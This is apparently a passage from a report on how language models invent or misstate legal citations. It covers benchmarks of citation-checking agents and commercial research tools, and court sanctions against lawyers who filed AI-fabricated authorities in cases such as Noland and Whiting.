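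The models had to pick out the faulty passages in 390 test excerpts. Without tools, they had only the excerpt and their memory. With tools, they worked as agents, choosing each action after seeing the result of the previous one. They had up to 30 steps per excerpt to look up citations in CourtListener, open and search opinions, and search the web. After each step, the model updated a record of what it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled.

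Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model with similar tools. Recall is the percentage of errors that a model found, and precision is the percentage of its warnings that were about real errors.

| Model | Recall, no tools | Precision, no tools | Recall, tools | Precision, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2 | 36.9 | 84.4 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5 | 25.3 | 66.9 | 16.9 |
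| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5 | 45.9 | 65.0 | 28.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.7 | 14.9 | 55.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 | 14.6 | 41.1 | 12.0 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | – | – | 62.8 | 76.1 |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In the May 2026 version, Liu and colleagues reported 82.8% recall and 47.6% precision for GPT-5 with tools, so comparisons need to specify the version.

Every model found more errors with tools, but three of the five also became less precise. GPT-5 improved on both measures, whereas GPT-4o's verdicts on CaseFacts did not improve when it could search the web. GPT-5 is a newer model, and it could also look up citations in a database of opinions.

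GPT-5's precision was 40.8%, so about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. For every 100 errors in the excerpts, it found about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms. Claude Code found only 63 but raised fewer false alarms, about 20.

The share of false alarms would be higher in an ordinary brief, which would have a smaller proportion of errors than LePhantomCite, where about a quarter of the citations contain one. If the models raised false alarms as often as they did in the test, then in a brief with 100 citations, five of them bad, GPT-5 would find four of the bad ones and raise about 38 false alarms. Claude Code would find three and raise about six. GPT-5 would still spare a lawyer more than half of the lookups, but the lawyer could not assume that a citation without a warning was correct.

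### Which errors the tools catch

The table gives recall by type of error for the two strongest systems, in percent:

| Type of error | GPT-5 with tools | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No such case | 100 | 93.5 |
| Wrong case name | 100 | 83.8 |
| Wrong page | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| Altered quotation | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| Misdescribed holding | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The perfect score for non-existent cases is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues invented the citations using series of law reports that don't exist. An experienced lawyer might recognize many of them as fake without looking anything up. The citation for Varghese is more convincing because it gave a real series and volume.

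The result for wrong names is more relevant to such cases because the planted names and citations were both real. A model had to detect that they didn't match, and GPT-5 always did.

Wrong page numbers are hard to detect partly because free sources often lack the page numbers of the printed reports. About a fifth of the opinions the agents opened had no page numbers or no usable text. A better model can't fully solve this problem without better data.

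Misdescribed holdings matter most to someone checking a claim, and GPT-5 missed about one in six. The test may also overstate how well models catch these errors. Many of the misdescribed holdings were model-written, and most model-written holdings were wrong, so a model that flagged all of them would usually have been right.

GPT-5 did better than the weaker models largely because it kept reading after it found a case. Searches inside opinions it had already opened made up 37% of its actions, compared with 15% for Qwen3-8B. About half of Qwen3-8B's actions were citation lookups.

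Such thorough checking takes many steps. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, although the typical excerpt in LePhantomCite has only two citations. It had not finished checking more than a third of the errors it missed, and it often repeated searches that had already failed. A full brief would be a much harder test, since the longest one Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

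The agents also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. They can evidently help check documents written by people.

### When a free database does not have the case

CourtListener has no entry for 132 of the correct citations in the test excerpts. Many of these use numbers that Westlaw or LexisNexis assign to decisions in their own databases. CourtListener may have the same decision without that number, or may not have it at all.

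A checker that treats a failed lookup as proof that a case was invented will therefore reject real cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these 132 citations as errors, Qwen3.6-27B flagged 62.1%, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%.

GPT-5 usually checked other sources before it reached a verdict. One excerpt cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, 2006 WL 644442, which CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case by the same number, so it accepted the citation. It confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left 33 unresolved.

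This method was fairly safe for briefs written before 2022. It is riskier now, because a fabricated citation can be copied from one filing into another. If a document's author did not read the opinion it cites, the citation is not good evidence that the case exists.

A failed lookup is a good reason to check a second source, but it doesn't prove that a citation is invented. About 10% of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener. For a rough estimate, suppose 6.57% of the citations in a draft are bad, as in GPT-5.1's drafts, and that CourtListener has none of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 citations, about 66 bad ones and 95 real ones would then be missing. A missing citation would still be more likely to be real than invented, but the chance that it was bad would have risen from under 7% to about 41%.

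Access to court opinions is a problem for people as well as models. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search, according to figures that Liu and colleagues cite, and the official federal system charges by the page. But in Canada, the free database CanLII has nearly complete coverage of court judgments since 2001.

### Tests of commercial research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, sell AI tools that search their own databases. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. LexisNexis has advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

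In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked three of these tools more than 200 questions and reviewed the answers by hand. They registered their questions in advance, so they could not drop inconvenient ones later. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or a false claim that a source supported a statement.

The three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals and answers without proper sources, to more than 60% of the questions.

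The advertisement and the error rates don't necessarily contradict each other, because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes this problem with both companies' tools. In the defender's example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence may give a plausible answer but cite a case that says something else.

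Magesh and colleagues explain that retrieval is difficult in law because search programs usually look for text that resembles the question, but a relevant authority must also come from the right court and period. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

These results describe the products of 2024. A newer comparison is much more favourable to AI tools. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gave 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT, three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. The four AI products scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), and the headline reports that they were more accurate than the lawyers. The trade report *Vals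 AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the comparison omits the market leaders, so it doesn't show whether Westlaw's and LexisNexis's tools have improved.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, did test these two companies' tools, but on statutes. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly.

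Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions that existed but also reported 596 that supposedly did not exist. Lexis+ AI found 29% of the real provisions and reported 97 that supposedly did not exist.

The scores are probably somewhat too low, because the answer key came from a US Department of Labor survey that had missed some provisions. Afane and colleagues corrected the key only for STARA, a research tool some of them had helped develop, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context. Even so, the results give little reason to trust a yes-or-no answer from either product without checking the statute.

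### A checker that must quote a rule

A checker can also restrict the model's answers. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that listens to a conversation, such as a traffic stop, and checks what people say about the law. It retrieves five rules, and the model has to restate the claim, choose one rule, quote the deciding words, and judge whether the claim matches the rule. Ordinary program code then turns this judgment into a verdict. If the model chooses no rule, the verdict is "not covered".

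The researchers tested the retrieval system on 141 claims about traffic stops and ran the same model without retrieval for comparison. They counted a serious error whenever a system labeled a true claim false or a false claim true.

| System | Accuracy | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 59.6% | 20 |
| With retrieved rules, verdict directly from the model | 78.7% | 13 |
| Full system, with quotation and verdict by code | 80.1% | 5 |

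Each row uses the same model and claims, so this is a cleaner comparison of memory and text than setting PARCEL beside CaseFacts. Retrieval accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while the requirement to quote and compare mainly prevents serious errors. The full system also abstains more often. It caught 39 of the 59 false claims and answered "not covered" for most of the rest.

A quotation doesn't guarantee that the model has understood the rule. The system accepted the claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 miles per hour while quoting a rule that sets it at 15. It also accepted "you can't arrest me over a seatbelt ticket" based on *Atwater*, a Supreme Court decision that holds the opposite. But because the answer includes the rule and the quotation, a user can notice such a mistake, which they couldn't do if the answer were only "supported".

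The system provides only a small test of case law. Its collection is almost entirely Florida and Texas statutes, plus 22 summaries of federal decisions. Forcha and colleagues wrote both the summaries and the test claims.

### The order of checks

These results suggest that a user should look up the citation first. This is the quickest check, and it reveals most invented cases and wrong names. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) recommends such checks and describes free tools for them. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener. If the case isn't on CourtListener, the user should try another database or ask a law librarian before concluding that it is invented.

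The next step is to read the passage that is supposed to support the claim, and enough of the opinion to see whether the passage comes from the majority or a dissent. A model can help find the passage, but it should quote the words it relies on so that the user can compare them with the claim. Reading the passage can show that a real case doesn't support the claim, which confirming that the case exists can't do.

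The user then has to find out how later courts have treated the case. CourtListener doesn't show whether a precedent is still good law, so this step usually requires a citator. Someone without access to one can search for later opinions that discuss the case, though this is slower and easier to get wrong.

A model's memory is most useful for deciding what to look up. For the claim about football games, for example, a model that remembers *Santa Fe Independent School District v. Doe* can suggest that the user read that decision as well as *Engel*.

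## What unverified checks have led to in court

When nobody checks what a model says about case law, some of its errors end up in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with these errors. According to Demir, it listed 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

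Charlotin's list grew from 116 cases on 25 May 2025, when Willison (2025) wrote about it, to 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Charlotin added about 750 more in the next five months.

### What the database counts

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions that do more than mention AI use in passing and in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used. Readers can send in cases he has missed. Most entries involve fake citations, but in an early one, a Brazilian lawyer filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

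Not every entry records a sanction, which is a penalty a court imposes for misconduct in a case. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026 and counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which only 116 were flagged for a professional sanction. Another count found dollar figures in 158 of the entries, with a median of $3,000, but these figures mix penalties with awards of legal fees.

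The role of AI is often inferred too. For 466 of the 587 entries, the database lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". The inference is usually reasonable, since Liu and colleagues describe made-up citations as rare before language models, but they also point to one that a court discussed in 2009.

The database can't show what share of filings contain these errors. It includes an error only if someone notices it, a court discusses it in writing, and Charlotin or a reader finds the decision. Nobody knows how many errors go unrecorded, or how many filings people prepare with AI. Suppose 10,000 filings a year contain invented cases. If courts went from catching and discussing 5% of them to 10%, the number of entries added each year could rise from 500 to 1,000 with no increase in bad filings. Judges and lawyers now know to look for fake citations, so better detection probably explains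 some of the database's growth.

### Three kinds of failure

Lawyers' guides now warn that a citation can fail in several ways. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026), for instance, lists nonexistent cases, invented quotations and skewed readings of real cases. The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Noland v. Land* (2025) and Judge John Bush's opinion for the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) give examples of all three.

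**Invented cases.** A brief in *Whiting* cited *Berg v. Knox County*, supposedly a 2024 Sixth Circuit decision on when a judge must step aside. The judges could not find it on Westlaw or in their own archive. They found three trial-court decisions with almost the same name, but none discussed that question. The only document on Westlaw that cited *Berg* was the brief itself, so a checker that searched for documents citing the case might have taken the brief as confirmation.

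A brief in *Noland* attributed an invented quotation about repeated motions for summary judgment (a ruling that ends a case without a trial) to *Schimmel v. Levin* (2011). *Schimmel* is a real case, but the opinion never mentions summary judgment.

The brief that cited *Berg* also misstated the holding of *Jones v. Hamilton County*, citing it for a rule that people without lawyers are exempt from a federal law on sanctions. In the real decision, the court stated no such rule and upheld sanctions under that law.

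Looking up a case in a database will expose an invented case, but finding the case is no evidence that a brief's claims about it are right. Searching the opinion for the quoted words will expose an invented quotation.

A word search can miss a misstated holding. A brief in *Noland* cited *Peake v. Underwood* for the rule that a second motion to end a case, filed without new facts or law, is frivolous and subject to sanctions. *Peake* does involve sanctions for a frivolous filing, so a search for those words would seem to support the citation. But that filing was a pleading, and the opinion does not discuss second motions, so a checker would have to read the passage to notice the error.

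The 933 matters with misused authorities may overlap with those involving invented cases, since one filing can contain both. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The figure of 933 is probably too low, because courts don't always count misstated holdings. In an order reproduced in Spill's *Court finds AI hallucinations in filing by former state senate candidate*, one court wanted to count only citations that were plainly made up. It left out real cases on the right topic even where the filing had completely mischaracterised the holding, though it called such citations "grossly misleading".

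### *Noland*: using chatbots to check a chatbot

Sylvia Noland sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over unpaid wages and commissions. She lost without a trial and appealed. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, filed an opening brief with 23 quotations from cases, 21 of which were fabricated.

Mostafavi told the court that he wrote the first drafts of his briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. Mixon identifies the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*.

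Mixon, a managing attorney at the court, draws too broad a lesson from one brief in concluding that AI cannot verify AI. GPT-5 found most of the planted errors in Liu and colleagues' test when it could search a database of court opinions. But a second chatbot working from memory has no court opinion to compare a quotation with, and neither would a third or fourth.

Mostafavi said he had not known that AI could invent authorities, and asked to file corrected briefs. The court believed he had not meant to deceive anyone, but it refused the request and fined him $10,000. It pointed out that the State Bar of California had warned lawyers about false AI output in November 2023. It also ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion and had another sent to the State Bar. The court did not dismiss Noland's appeal, because she was not to blame, but she lost on the merits.

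The court denied her opponents' request for legal fees, partly because they had not pointed out the fabrications. They seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the judges raised the problem.

### *Whiting*: refusing to explain the checking

The appeals in *Whiting* arose from lawsuits over a 2022 fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. The city questioned the other side's citations in a footnote to its brief. The judges went through the briefs and found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact, not counting typing errors or sloppy citations.

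The court ordered the two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to explain why they should not face sanctions. Among other things, it asked who wrote the briefs, whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked the citations. It also required them to provide a copy of every authority they had cited. Irion and Egli refused to answer and argued that the order was void because the clerk, rather than a judge, had signed it.

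Bush also rejected the argument that these questions intruded on confidential legal work. A lawyer can say whether and how someone checked a brief's citations without revealing legal advice or earlier drafts, so a court can ask the lawyer to describe the check.

Each lawyer had to pay $15,000. Together, they also had to pay the other side's legal fees for all three appeals and double its court costs. The court referred them to its chief judge for possible discipline. Bush justified the harsh penalties by citing the lawyers' defiance and earlier disciplinary records, and wrote that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate".

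Because the lawyers never answered, nobody knows what checking they did, if any. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations. The court did not need to, since lawyers have the same duty to check citations whether or not AI produced them.

A lawyer's response to being caught can affect the penalty. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill, the court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing.

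### *Mercante* and errors from paid research tools

Tools sold to lawyers can lead to the same failure. Demir reports that in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Six months earlier, in *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer had admitted using CoCounsel, another Westlaw product. According to Vaquill, the Sixth Circuit warned that lawyers run this risk even when a tool comes from a company they trust.

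Because these tools usually link to real cases, confirming that a case exists exposes fewer of their errors than it would of a chatbot's.

In a recent Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers who shared responsibility for a brief had broken conduct rules over its false, AI-generated authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Two of them received $3,000 sanctions. The third, the local counsel, avoided a fine after accepting responsibility for the errors and explaining that he had received the brief at the last minute.

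### The duty to verify

Lawyers had to check their authorities long before chatbots existed. Under California law, a lawyer who signs a filing must believe, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. Federal courts have a similar rule. In *Noland*, the court said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", whatever its source. Bush quoted this standard in *Whiting* and added that even one fake case can justify sanctions.

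According to Vaquill, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) makes the amount of checking needed for AI-assisted legal work depend on the tool and the task. *Noland* is stricter about court filings and does not let lawyers check only a sample of citations, even if the tool has a low error rate.

Several authorities have moved to put the duty in more explicit terms:

- **Texas.** On 26 June 2026 the state's Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to rules under which anyone signing a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Demir still described this as a proposal in October.
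- **California lawyers.** The State Bar proposed amending its rule on honesty towards courts so that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and the change had not taken effect by October.
- **California courts.** Rule 10.430, in force since 1 September 2025, requires the courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output.

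At least one southern state has changed its rules to require verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it, according to Vaquill.

These rules mostly restate a duty lawyers already have, but they would make it harder for a lawyer to plead ignorance, as Mostafavi did. The Texas wording seems the most useful because it covers holdings, so a lawyer who had confirmed only that the cases exist could not safely sign the statement.

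California's rule for courts addresses the risk of invented authorities in judges' own orders. Demir notes that Charlotin's database includes such orders, and an invented authority in an order could do more harm than one in a brief because other people may rely on the order as law.

### People without lawyers or paid databases

Vaquill counted 885 of the 1,492 American entries (59%) as involving people representing themselves. The number of entries involving lawyers has also risen quickly, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October.

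Lawyers in the database mostly work in small practices. An analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society covered 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were small or had only one lawyer. This doesn't show that small firms make more errors per filing, because the analysis doesn't account for their share of all filings. But small firms are less likely to have someone whose job is to check citations, and a subscription to a legal research database is a larger expense for them.

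Steven Feldman, a lawyer who worked alone, told another lawyer that he could not verify some citations because he had given up a research database that had become too expensive. Judge Katherine Polk Failla was not persuaded, and after three filings with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations, she entered a default judgment against his client in a trademark suit because of his conduct, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026). She later ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the errors, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

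Courts are often more lenient with people who don't have lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York state cases in a year in which judges responded to false citations or other false information with sanctions or warnings. Six involved people representing themselves, one of whom blamed a lack of access to specialised legal resources. The judges did not impose large fines on non-lawyers. But in a 2023 Maine case in Charlotin's database, the court dismissed the complaint of a person without a lawyer and made them pay the other side's fees and costs.

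Liu and colleagues argue that sanctions alone will not solve the problem. Courts impose them unevenly, and only after someone has filed a false citation. People without lawyers often don't know that AI can invent cases, and they may have no commercial database to check them in. Fining these people for missing a false citation may not give them a better way to catch the next one.

The growing number of cases does not prove that sanctions deter no one. AI use has grown too, and the number might have risen faster without sanctions. Sanctions make more sense for lawyers like Mostafavi, who could have read the cases and did not. The argument that sanctions don't work is stronger for people who would check a citation if they knew they had to and had the means.

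Liu and colleagues recommend giving people without lawyers plain guidance on what AI gets wrong, better free access to court opinions, and automated tools for checking citations. Guidance is probably the quickest to provide, since a court could include a warning with the forms it already gives them, but a warning is of limited use to someone who cannot open the case to check it.
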